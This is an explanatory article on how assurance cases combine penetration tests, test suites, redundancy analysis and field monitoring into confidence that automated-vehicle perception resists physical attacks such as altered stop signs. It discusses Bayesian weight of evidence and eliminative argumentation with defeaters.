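# Combining Different Kinds of Evidence into Confidence That Vehicle Perception Resists Attack

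## The claim, the attacker and the four kinds of evidence

Automated vehicles steer and brake using a picture of the road built by their sensors and software. People in the street can interfere with that picture without touching the vehicle, for instance by altering a road sign or aiming a laser at a sensor. A manufacturer that claims its vehicles resist such interference usually has several kinds of evidence rather than one decisive proof: reports from testers who tried to fool the vehicle, scores from collections of test cases, an engineering analysis of what happens when one sensor is wrong, and records from vehicles already on the road. Assurance is the branch of engineering that studies how much confidence such evidence justifies. Researchers have developed several methods for combining the evidence into one judgment, and all of them need a claim precise enough that it could be shown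 to be false.

### Perception and physical attack

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual design as a chain of perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and their positions. Planning uses the list to choose a path, and control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can affect braking.

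Most of the raw data comes from cameras, lidar and radar. A neural network processes each camera image, draws a box around every object it detects and gives the box a label, such as "pedestrian", and a score. Engineers often call this score the detector's confidence, but it is unrelated to confidence in a claim, which is a person's probability that a statement about the system is true. Lidar measures distances with a laser and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar has a coarser resolution, but it measures range and speed and keeps working in fog and rain. Software then fuses these sources, either by merging the raw data before it looks for objects or by reconciling each sensor's separate detections.

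A physical attack changes what the sensors receive without tampering with the vehicle's computers. For example, someone might put printed stickers on a stop sign. A human driver can still read the sign, but the detector may mislabel it or miss it entirely, and the vehicle then drives into the junction. Lidar and radar help little here because they mostly measure where the sign is, not what is printed on it. An up-to-date stored map that lists the sign could help. Khan and colleagues sort the published attacks into 20 methods. Some make the vehicle detect obstacles that do not exist, others hide real ones, and most of the studies attack a single sensor.

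### The attacker and the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what the manufacturer assumes attackers want, know and can do. For the stop sign, it might describe someone who wants vehicles to drive through the junction without stopping, who owns a car of the same model and has read the research literature, and who can put up printed material but has no laser equipment. If any of these assumptions changes, the evidence has to change too, because a test with stickers, for example, doesn't show whether the system resists a laser.

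The attacker's knowledge matters most. An adaptive attacker knows or studies the defences and designs the attack to get past them, whereas rain, rust and fading don't target the detector's weaknesses. Suppose the manufacturer adds a filter that catches every sticker in its test collection. The filter may work very well against vandals who copy last year's stickers. But an adaptive attacker buys the car and tries new designs until one gets through, so the filter's success rate on the test collection is a poor guide to how well it will stop that attacker.

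UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. The list includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not include altered road signs, but manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", so they still cannot ignore them. A company that simply copied the list into its threat model would leave altered signs out of the model and out of every test planned from it.

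### What the claim has to contain

The claim "the system is robust" cannot be assessed because it doesn't specify which attacks or conditions it covers. If a tester uses a projector at night to make the system miss a stop sign, the manufacturer can reply that the claim never covered projectors or night driving. Ten thousand passed tests do not help either, because nobody can tell how much of the claim they cover. Mohamad (2023) makes the same point about "acceptably secure" in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, arguing that nobody can judge whether a product meets that description without a stated context and level of security.

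Compare an invented claim, with invented numbers:

> The attacker can attach printed material to a stop sign and owns and has studied a vehicle of the same model as the target, but has no access to the target vehicle or the manufacturer's network. This attacker cannot find an alteration that leaves the sign readable to a human driver but makes the perception system, on more than 1 in 100 approaches, either miss the sign or report it too late for the vehicle to stop at the line. The claim applies to dry urban roads in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h, and to the current software release in its first twelve months.

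Someone could clearly show this claim to be false, because it specifies the attacker, the driving conditions, the harmful outcome and the period. The clause about human readers excludes theft of the sign, which would defeat human drivers too. The claim has a time limit because software and attack research change.

The words "cannot find an alteration" make the figure of 1 in 100 apply to the worst alteration within the attacker's means, not the average one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible alterations, of which 999 never work and one works on every approach. The average success rate is 1 in 1,000, which is below the limit, but the claim is still false because an adaptive attacker who finds the one that works will use it every time.

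The claim is precise, so it does not cover rain, darkness or lasers. A manufacturer who cares about those must either make further claims or admit to leaving them out.

### The assurance case

An assurance case connects such a claim to its support. It is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses "cybersecurity case" for an argument that the cybersecurity risks are not unreasonable. The field's current vocabulary standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (second edition, December 2025).

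An assurance case connects a claim to evidence through an argument, which people tend to neglect. For example, the argument might be that the detector reads the sign under every alteration within the attacker's means or that, where it fails, a comparison with the stored map catches the failure in time. Each half is a smaller claim that needs its own support. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, hold that collecting the evidence from development work is no longer enough to release an automated vehicle, and that manufacturers also need a coherent argument. Building one is harder because, as Mohamad found, companies mostly produce security evidence team by team, with no organisation-wide framework. The people who ran the penetration test may therefore never have compared assumptions with the people who analysed the sensors.

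Two notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation, which the safety researcher Tim Kelly proposed, a diagram shows goals (the claims), strategies for splitting a goal into smaller ones, solutions (pointers to evidence) and the context in which they hold. Claims-Argument-Evidence has nodes for claims, arguments and evidence, and an argument node gives the reason why the items below it are enough to establish the claim above. Both notations can also include defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning might be wrong.

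### Four kinds of evidence

ISO/SAE define a penetration test as testing that mimics real-world attacks to find ways of compromising the security goals. For perception, a team with a budget, a deadline and perhaps a spare vehicle tries to stop the system from detecting the signs. The result shows whether this team found an attack that works with the means and time it had.

A test suite is a fixed collection of cases with a rule for passing. The cases may be altered images, recorded drives, simulated scenes or physical signs on a test track. Engineers can rerun the suite on every software release. It measures how often a given release produces the right output on those cases.

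In redundancy analysis, engineers assume that an attack has fooled one sensor and use the vehicle's design to trace whether the remaining sources would still lead it to the right conclusion. UNECE lists a mitigation based on the same idea, which is to correlate data from different sources to counter the manipulation of sensor data. Because engineers assume that the other sources are right, the analysis does not show whether one attack could make several sources wrong together. Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the fusion software.

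Monitoring data comes from vehicles in service. It includes logs, fault reports, near misses and, for a manufacturer selling under Regulation No. 155, the results of continually searching vehicle data for attacks. It shows which recorded events somebody recognised as attacks over a given distance and number of months.

Answering these questions does not establish the claim, because the claim covers every alteration an attacker could find and the evidence covers only those that somebody tried, imagined or noticed. Inferring the claim from the evidence therefore takes judgment, and people usually state that judgment as a probability.

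### The probability needed

Confidence in a claim is the subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. "Subjective" means that the number belongs to an assessor with particular information, so two careful assessors may differ. The probability before the assessor takes account of an item of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio connects them. It states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds, the rule is a multiplication:

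posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, an assessor gives the stop-sign claim a prior of 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3. The vehicle then passes test suite A. The assessor puts the probability of a pass at 0.9 if the claim is true and at 0.3 if it is false. The 0.3 is well above zero because a false claim only means that some alteration works, and suite A may not contain it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 2 to 1 and confidence rises to 0.67.

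Now the vehicle passes suite B, for which the assessor holds the same two probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 6 to 1, or a confidence of 0.86. This step is valid only if the results of A and B are conditionally independent given the claim, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about the result of B from the result of A. If B instead contains the same cases as A under a new name, the vehicle passes B whenever it passes A. The pass on B then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and confidence stays at 0.67.

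Plain independence is a different condition. It would mean that the result of A carries no information about the result of B, even for someone who does not know whether the claim is true. Two useful tests of one claim should fail that condition, because both results depend on whether the claim is true. Before A, the assessor expects B to pass with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. After A has passed, and assuming conditional independence, that probability rises to 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.70. The multiplication requires that nothing else connects the two results. A shared blind spot, a kind of attack that both suites would fail to reveal, is such a connection.

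### Confidence and risk

A confidence of 0.86 means that the assessor gives a probability of 0.14 to the claim being false, not that 14 per cent of attacks succeed. If the claim is false, the best alteration might work on 2 approaches in 100 or on all of them. Risk is a separate quantity, which ISO/SAE express in terms of how feasible an attack is and how much harm it does.

Confidence in a claim is different from the safety of the vehicle. An assessor may be almost certain that attackers succeed on no more than half of all approaches, but a vehicle that can be fooled that often is dangerous. The same assessor may have only modest confidence in a very demanding claim about a shuttle that moves at walking pace, even though a missed sign would seldom hurt anyone. The stop-sign claim also includes no estimate of how often people will attempt an attack.

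Loba and colleagues build this distinction into the structure of the case. A risk argument traces the causal chain through which the design reduces harm, and separate confidence arguments give the reasons for trusting that chain. Industry is making a similar distinction. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) presented two concepts that the working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 was developing. Cybersecurity assurance levels set how rigorous the engineering must be to justify confidence. Targeted attack feasibility sets how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place.

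### Which rules ask for the argument

ISO/SAE 21434 is still in its first edition, published in August 2021. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take three years or more, so it could appear in about 2029 at the earliest. According to Mohamad, the standard makes a security assurance case mandatory. It gives less guidance on what the case should contain; Wooderson calls its requirements on testing and validation "very high-level". A technical report with more guidance, for information only, was due in early 2026.

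UL 4600 is the main American safety standard. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition in March of that year, and the catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists that edition as the most recent. The standard is based on a safety case, and Loba and colleagues note that it gives criteria for judging one but no process for constructing the argument.

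Regulation No. 155 is binding wherever a country applies it. A manufacturer must document its risk assessment, protections and test results, must test the protections sufficiently before approval, and must report its monitoring findings at least once a year. These are components of an assurance case, but the regulation does not require an explicit argument connecting them.

The newer United Nations rules for automated driving do require a safety case. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

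Their legal status is not yet settled. Under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the treaty version, Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, a period still running in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about one month. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, exists for countries such as the United States that belong to a different agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that each of those countries must still decide how much of the text to bring into its own law.

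Most of these documents address accidents and computer intrusion more directly than stickers on signs. BSI's *PAS 11281:2026* (2026), a revised British code of practice, comes closer because it makes recommendations on cyber, cyber-physical and physical security risks that could compromise the safety of connected vehicles.

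## What one piece of evidence is worth

Whichever of these rules a manufacturer follows, someone has to read each report and decide how much it should raise confidence in the claim. If a team tries for two weeks to hide a stop sign from the vehicle and fails, that is encouraging. But a team can fail because the vehicle's perception resists attack or because the team tried the wrong things, and the report looks much the same in both cases.

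### Measured and useful claims

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide the argument from evidence to claim into two steps. (Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging assurance cases.) The evidence first supports a measured claim, which states what somebody observed. The measured claim then supports a useful claim, which states what the observation means for the property that matters. In their example, the measured claim is that a set of software tests reached a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code. The second step requires a theory of testing, which somebody has to write down and defend.

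For a penetration test, the measured claim might be that four testers spent ten days with printed material on one software release and found no alteration that defeated the vehicle's perception. The useful claim is the stop-sign claim, which covers every alteration the attacker could find. The test log leaves little doubt about the measured claim, so nearly all the doubt lies in inferring the useful claim from it. That inference may also depend on a sideclaim, a stated condition that must hold for the reasoning to be valid, such as that the test vehicle ran the same software as the vehicles on sale.

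People easily skip the step from a measured claim to a useful one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recall that during the Second World War the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the figures covered only planes that had returned. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engines tended not to return, so he recommended armouring the engines. The Air Force had nearly treated a measurement of damage to surviving planes as evidence of which damage planes could survive.

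### Why the posterior is not enough

An assessor's confidence after seeing a piece of evidence, called the posterior, doesn't by itself show what the evidence is worth, because it also depends on the prior, the confidence the assessor started with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assessor is already 95 per cent confident and receives a report that the testers would have written whether or not the vehicle was vulnerable. Their confidence stays at 95 per cent. A second assessor starts at 50 per cent, receives a result that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and ends at 91 per cent. Comparing only the posteriors would rank the worthless report above the informative result.

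Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to check whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. One measure they recommend for this comes from the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

E is the measured claim, C is the useful claim, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. The weight of evidence is zero if E is equally probable whether or not C is true, and negative if E counts against C. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so adding the weight of evidence to the prior log-odds gives the posterior log-odds.

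Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the practical use of weight of evidence to wartime codebreaking, where Alan Turing named its unit, the deciban. A deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good objects to the simpler measure of subtracting the prior from the posterior. It treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1, even though no finite weight of evidence can produce certainty.

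The measure is useful in practice because calculating it requires the assessor to estimate P(E | not C), the probability that a vulnerable vehicle would have produced the same clean report. Bloomfield and Rushby care more that people consider this probability than about the exact number, and they advise against using a numerical threshold as a rigid test. Once the assessor accepts that the evidence distinguishes C from not C, Bloomfield and Rushby use the posterior, multiplied by the confidence in any sideclaim, as the confidence figure.

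### A clean penetration test

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a vehicle whose perception resists attack always passes the penetration test, and a vulnerable vehicle passes 40 per cent of the time because the testers overlook its weakness. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, or about 4 decibans. A prior of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, so a pass raises the odds to 2.5 to 1 and confidence to 71 per cent.

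The 40 per cent figure assumes that the testers had some chance of finding whatever weakness the vehicle has. But they may know only the sticker patterns in published papers, and half of the possible vulnerabilities, weighted by probability, may not be among those patterns. A vehicle with one of those vulnerabilities would always pass, so the probability that a vulnerable vehicle passes would rise to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, or about one and a half decibans, and a pass would raise confidence from 50 to only 59 per cent.

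| Invented case | Vulnerable vehicle passes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vulnerability within the repertoire | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Half within it | 70% | 1.43 | 59% |
| Half within it, testers never overlook one they know | 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 80% within it, ordinary testers | 52% | 1.92 | 66% |

More time helps the testers only with the kinds of attack they know. In the third row they never miss an attack of those kinds, yet a clean result raises confidence to no more than 67 per cent. A clean result from ordinary testers who know more kinds of attack raises it almost as much.

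A failed test is far more informative than a passed one. If the testers find an alteration within the threat model that works on more than 1 approach in 100, and the result is sound, the claim is false, however likely it seemed before the test.

It is hard to find a basis for a number like 40 per cent. A manufacturer could plant weaknesses in vehicles and count how many the testers find, but whoever planted them would also be limited to the kinds of weakness they know.

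### A test suite that scores the detector

Many test suites attack only the detector. The result might be that the detector missed the sign in 5 per cent of several thousand pictures of altered stop signs. Researchers call this model-level attack success because it describes the neural network, but the useful claim is about the vehicle.

A vulnerable vehicle could easily get this good score, because the alteration that defeats it may be missing from the suite or hidden in the average. A resistant vehicle could also get a bad score, because a stored map or a memory of earlier camera images may correct the detector's mistakes. In the penetration test a resistant vehicle always passed, so the top of the fraction was 1. Here the top is lower and the bottom may be as high as it was in that test, so the ratio is closer to 1. A score from the same suite can be strong evidence that one release of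 the detector is better than another, even if it is weak evidence that the vehicle will stop.

### What happened on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how far detector results carry over to commercial cars. They reproduced three published attacks that hide traffic signs, prepared each one against two publicly available detectors, and tested them on cars whose software they could not inspect. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), giving 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The team ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

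The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks carried over to unfamiliar detectors, so applying that average to these cars would have overestimated the success rate almost eightfold.

The published figures were no better a guide to individual attacks. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, worked on none of the cars, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, was one of two that worked every time. Both of those succeeded against the stop-sign function of the same car, on which six attacks were tried. For a claim about the worst alteration, these two successes matter much more than the average of 6.67 per cent.

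Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack rarely works. If the runs are independent, an attack that works on 1 approach in 10 will fail three times in a row with probability 0.73, and one that works on 1 approach in 100 will do so with probability 0.97. Three failures therefore favour the lower rate by a ratio of only 1.33, or a little over one deciban. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

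### Spatial memorisation

One reason for the failures may be a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its location in memory. Because such a car needs to detect a sign only once, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once.

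The team put this into formulas. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let x be the probability that the attack fools the detector on any one stretch. The probability of success against the whole system is then:

- x^m for hiding a real sign
- 1 − (1 − x)^m for creating a false one

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these come to 3.1 per cent and 96.9 per cent. The model-level figure is 50 per cent in both cases, so it is 46.9 percentage points too high for the hiding attack and too low by the same amount for the false sign. Nobody has measured this gap on a car. It comes from the formulas, which treat the stretches as independent. An attack that fools the detector at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 15, and the stronger that connection is, the smaller the gap.

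Wang and colleagues then measured the published attacks outdoors against academic detectors and rescored them with the formulas. One hiding attack's score fell from 56.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent, largely because it did badly at short range. Another method included both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. The hiding attack was about three times as successful by the usual score, but with memory included, the false-sign attack scored 87.6 per cent and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent.

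Memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the road results, because the one car that did not memorise signs resisted every attack, while the car that failed did memorise them. Wang and colleagues call memorisation only a potential major factor and do not settle what the other causes are.

### Errors in both directions

A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a new false-sign attack on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial vehicles. The vehicles displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs, so false signs proved as dangerous on the road as the formulas suggest. This is consistent with the low figure for hiding attacks, but a manufacturer would have been wrong to infer from that figure that production cars resist altered scenery in general.

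Ma and colleagues also tested attacks on a complete driving system in simulation. Their own attack made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while the older false-sign attacks never did. One of those older attacks had fooled its target detector 98.6 per cent of the time, but it worked only at close range, too late to affect the driving.

The attacker's goal can matter as much as how well the attack fools the network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used printed patches to attack three complete driving programs in a simulator. Patches meant to stop the vehicle worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it off course also misled the neural networks, but in the two programs that the team analysed, the vehicle stayed on course because control software and rules based on satellite positioning overrode the network.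 When the team switched off those rules in one program, the patches pushed the vehicle out of its lane. The attacker in this study knew the network but not the rules, so the result gives little reason to expect the same protection against an adaptive attacker. An analysis of redundancy therefore has to consider an attack on both the network and the rules.

### Questions to settle before combining anything

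An assessor who wants to combine one item of evidence with others should first be able to answer these questions about it:

- What did somebody actually observe, with which attacks and on which software release?
- Does the observation concern the detector, the dashboard display or the movement of the vehicle? The road tests by Wang's and Ma's teams went only as far as the display.
- How often would a vulnerable vehicle have produced the same result? A year in service without a recorded attack, for example, means little if nobody tried one.
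- How often would a resistant vehicle have produced it?
- Did the testers look for the worst alteration, and could they study the defences and try again, or does the result average over a fixed collection?
- Which sideclaims does the step to the useful claim need, and who has checked them?
- Does another item rely on the same attacks, tools or people?

If nobody can give even a rough range for how often a vulnerable vehicle would pass a test, analysts can't assign a likelihood ratio to the result, but they can keep it in the assurance case as background.

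## Eliminative argumentation: confidence by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation is a method of building an assurance case by removing doubts. Engineers list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim, then try to show that each one is unfounded. For example, a passed penetration test might be misleading because the testers knew only the sticker patterns in published papers, or because the test vehicle ran old software. Analysts can usually identify such reasons even when they can't say how often a vulnerable vehicle would pass the test. Under this method, confidence depends on which doubts the engineers have identified and removed, and is not a probability.

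### From Bacon to assurance cases

Francis Bacon proposed the underlying idea in 1620. As Graydon recounts in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016), a NASA report, Bacon scorned the habit of supporting a general rule by listing cases that agree with it. He thought support should grow with the number of relevant circumstances in which the rule had held, and that a single counterexample could refute it.

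In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a ranking. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees that return to a dish of sugar on blue card may be recognising the colour, or the dish's smell or shape, so the experimenter has to vary those too. Cohen ordered the variables, starting with those most likely to prove the rule wrong, and made each test include all the earlier ones. A rule that passes the first i of n tests has the grade i|n. Repeating a test may reveal that an earlier result was a mistake, but it never raises the grade. Similarly, ten thousand approaches to one altered stop sign show a great deal about how a vehicle handles that alteration, but they don't show how it handles a different one.

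Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought the idea into engineering in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They wanted to explain why a piece of evidence should increase confidence in an assurance case. They argued that evidence does so only by removing a reason for doubt, so a test that removes none is irrelevant even if the system passes it.

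### Three kinds of defeater

The arguments in an assurance case are defeasible, which means that the evidence can be true and the claim still false. Goodenough and colleagues write such an argument as:

if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody ever knows the complete list of exceptions.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, drew attention to undermining ones. For the stop-sign claim they might look like this:

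- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, an arrangement of stickers within the attacker's means hides the sign on 1 approach in 10.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the penetration testers' vehicle ran a different software release from the vehicles on sale.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the testers worked carefully on the right software, but they knew only published patterns.

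If a rebutting defeater is true, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to improve the vehicle or narrow the claim. If an undermining or undercutting defeater is true, the vehicle may still resist every attack, but this evidence doesn't show that it does.

### The procedure

Goodenough and colleagues set out the procedure in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), using the keypad of a medical device as their example. Here it is for an invented case about stickers:

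1. State the claim. No arrangement of stickers within the attacker's means makes the vehicle miss a stop sign, or report it too late, on more than 1 approach in 100.
2. List what would show the claim to be false, before thinking about how to answer it. Skilled testers might find such an arrangement, or vehicles in service might already have missed signs with stickers on them.
3. Attach evidence against each of these doubts. In this case, a penetration test found no such arrangement, and a year of service records contains no such miss.
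4. Look for reasons why the evidence might be wrong, or might be right but insufficient, and try to remove those as well.
5. Stop where a further doubt would not be credible. Engineers mark that point as an assumption, which a reviewer can challenge.

After step 4, the invented case might look like this:

| Evidence | Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean penetration test | The test vehicle ran a different software release | Undermining | Removed: the build records match |
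| Clean penetration test | The testers did not log every miss | Undermining | Removed: a second person checked the video |
| Clean penetration test | The testers could not study the defences and try again | Undercutting | Removed: they had the design documents and a vehicle |
| Clean penetration test | The testers knew only published patterns | Undercutting | Remains |
| Clean service records | The records omit signs that the vehicle never detected | Undermining | Remains |
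| Clean service records | Hardly anyone attacked a vehicle | Undercutting | Remains |

### A score that is not a fraction

The engineers have removed three of the six doubts, so the score is 3|6, read as "three out of six". Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability. The two doubts from step 2 are not counted separately because the six more specific ones have replaced them.

A score of 3|6 means that the engineers thought of six doubts and removed three, so it differs from 1|2, which means that they thought of only two and removed one. The score 3|6 does not mean that the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt".

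The 2012 report illustrates the difference with a small program of four code blocks. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error so gross that running the block always reveals it. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or 0.996. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999, which looks like little progress. The Baconian score goes from 0|4 to 3|4, which Goodenough and colleagues find a better description of what the test achieved. They accept that people also want to know how likely a system is to be safe, so they put the probability into the claim itself and then look for doubts about that claim.

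A weakness of the score is that it depends on how the engineer divides up the doubts. The same program has two routes through its code, and the test followed one. An engineer who lists one doubt per route instead of one per block gets 1|2 instead of 3|4 from the same test, though one doubt remains either way. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare scores from different arguments, and they advise engineers to concentrate on the doubts that remain.

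Even the number of remaining doubts can mislead when two items of evidence share a doubt, because the method counts a shared doubt only once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a penetration test and a test suite each face three doubts and the manufacturer removes two for each. If all six doubts are different, the combined score is 4|6 and two remain. If the test and the suite face the same three doubts, the score is 2|3 and only one remains. But that doubt might be that the testers and the suite's developers relied on the same published attacks. The evidence would then be weaker despite the shorter list of doubts, because neither item could make up for the gaps in the other.

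### Graydon's critique

Graydon objects that Cohen's grades were ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, they give an order but not the distances between them, so adding or multiplying them makes no sense. Even the order is meaningful only if, as Cohen required, the tests suit one type of hypothesis, run in order of importance and each include the earlier ones. Goodenough and colleagues dropped these conditions and counted defeaters instead, as if every defeater mattered equally.

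Defeaters clearly differ in importance. Graydon imagines a claim about software that rests on a test report. One defeater is that the testers used the wrong version of the software. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. An engineer who removes either one alone scores 1|2, even though the first is a serious problem and the second is absurd.

The Software Engineering Institute team knew that defeaters differ in importance, but replied that developers would not pad a case with trivial ones, just as they would not pad a safety case with trivial hazards. Graydon answers that honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters, as the blocks and routes show. The score might still be useful if most defeaters were about equally important, but he found no published evidence that they are. He recommends renaming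 the measure and telling readers that nobody has validated it.

This criticism does not apply to the list of doubts itself. Graydon himself co-wrote an earlier proposal in which engineers record each doubt and the reason for dismissing or accepting it, without calculating anything. Some comparisons also remain valid, because they need no arithmetic. If a manufacturer judges two software releases against the same list, and the newer one's evidence removes all the doubts that the older one's evidence did, plus one more, the newer release is better supported. A score of 0|n still means that nobody has removed any doubt, and n|n still means that no listed doubt remains.

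### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters without a Baconian score. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets an engineer attach a defeater to any part of the case. It may start as a vague suspicion that something is missing. Someone then investigates and builds a small argument to support it. If that argument succeeds, the developers have to repair the case, and perhaps the vehicle, or explicitly accept the problem as a residual doubt. If it fails, they can keep the refuted defeater as a comment for later reviewers who have the same worry.

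One defeater can refute another. Suppose a reviewer objects that the penetration testers knew only published patterns, and supports this by noting that both learned the subject from the same survey. A second defeater might attack that support by showing that one tester had spent a year designing new patterns. Merely denying the objection would achieve nothing, since "it is not true that the claim is not true" just repeats the claim.

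Bloomfield and colleagues classify every claim as true, false or unsupported, although in 2024 their software could not yet assess claims as false. An unresolved defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with the claims above it, up to the top of the case. With three doubts outstanding, the sticker claim would be unsupported rather than 3|6. This method avoids adding up unequal doubts, but a trivial defeater blocks the case as completely as a serious one until somebody refutes or accepts it.

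A true defeater normally leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, because it may not contradict the claim exactly. For example, the detector might miss an altered sign, but the vehicle might still stop because of its stored map. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore have a separate category, the exact defeater, which is the precise negation of a claim and takes the place of a supporting argument. If the exact defeater is false, the claim is true, and if it is true, the claim is false. In their example, the claim is that a newly installed light is OK. The exact defeater is that the light is not OK, and the engineer refutes it by ruling out faults in the bulb, switch and wiring.

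Eliminative argumentation puts an exact defeater, "the system is unsafe", at the top of the case, and engineers then refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a "contrary approach" because Assurance 2.0 favours a positive argument for why the system is safe. They agree that arguing the other side helps counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

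A negative argument that rules out faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring does not show that the light works unless those are the only places a fault could be. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that turning a positive argument into a negative one is a fallacy unless the "if" in the positive argument is really an "if and only if". Their example has this gap, because all three parts may be fine today while the bulb is about to wear out. A positive argument also has to show that the list is complete, since it needs a sideclaim that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all that matter.

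### Experience in industry

BlackBerry QNX sells an operating system certified for safety-critical use, including in cars. Its engineers prepared assurance cases in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and each one satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, they switched to listing and removing doubts. Hobbs reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) that this uncovered more than twenty problems the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed some immediately. For others that needed more time, it submitted thirteen formal requests to the certification body with plans to fix them.

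Hobbs attributes the improvement to how the engineers asked their questions. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they followed this rule. But when asked if they could think of a time when somebody hadn't followed it, some recalled that people did not always publish new results after a reviewer had sent the code back for changes.

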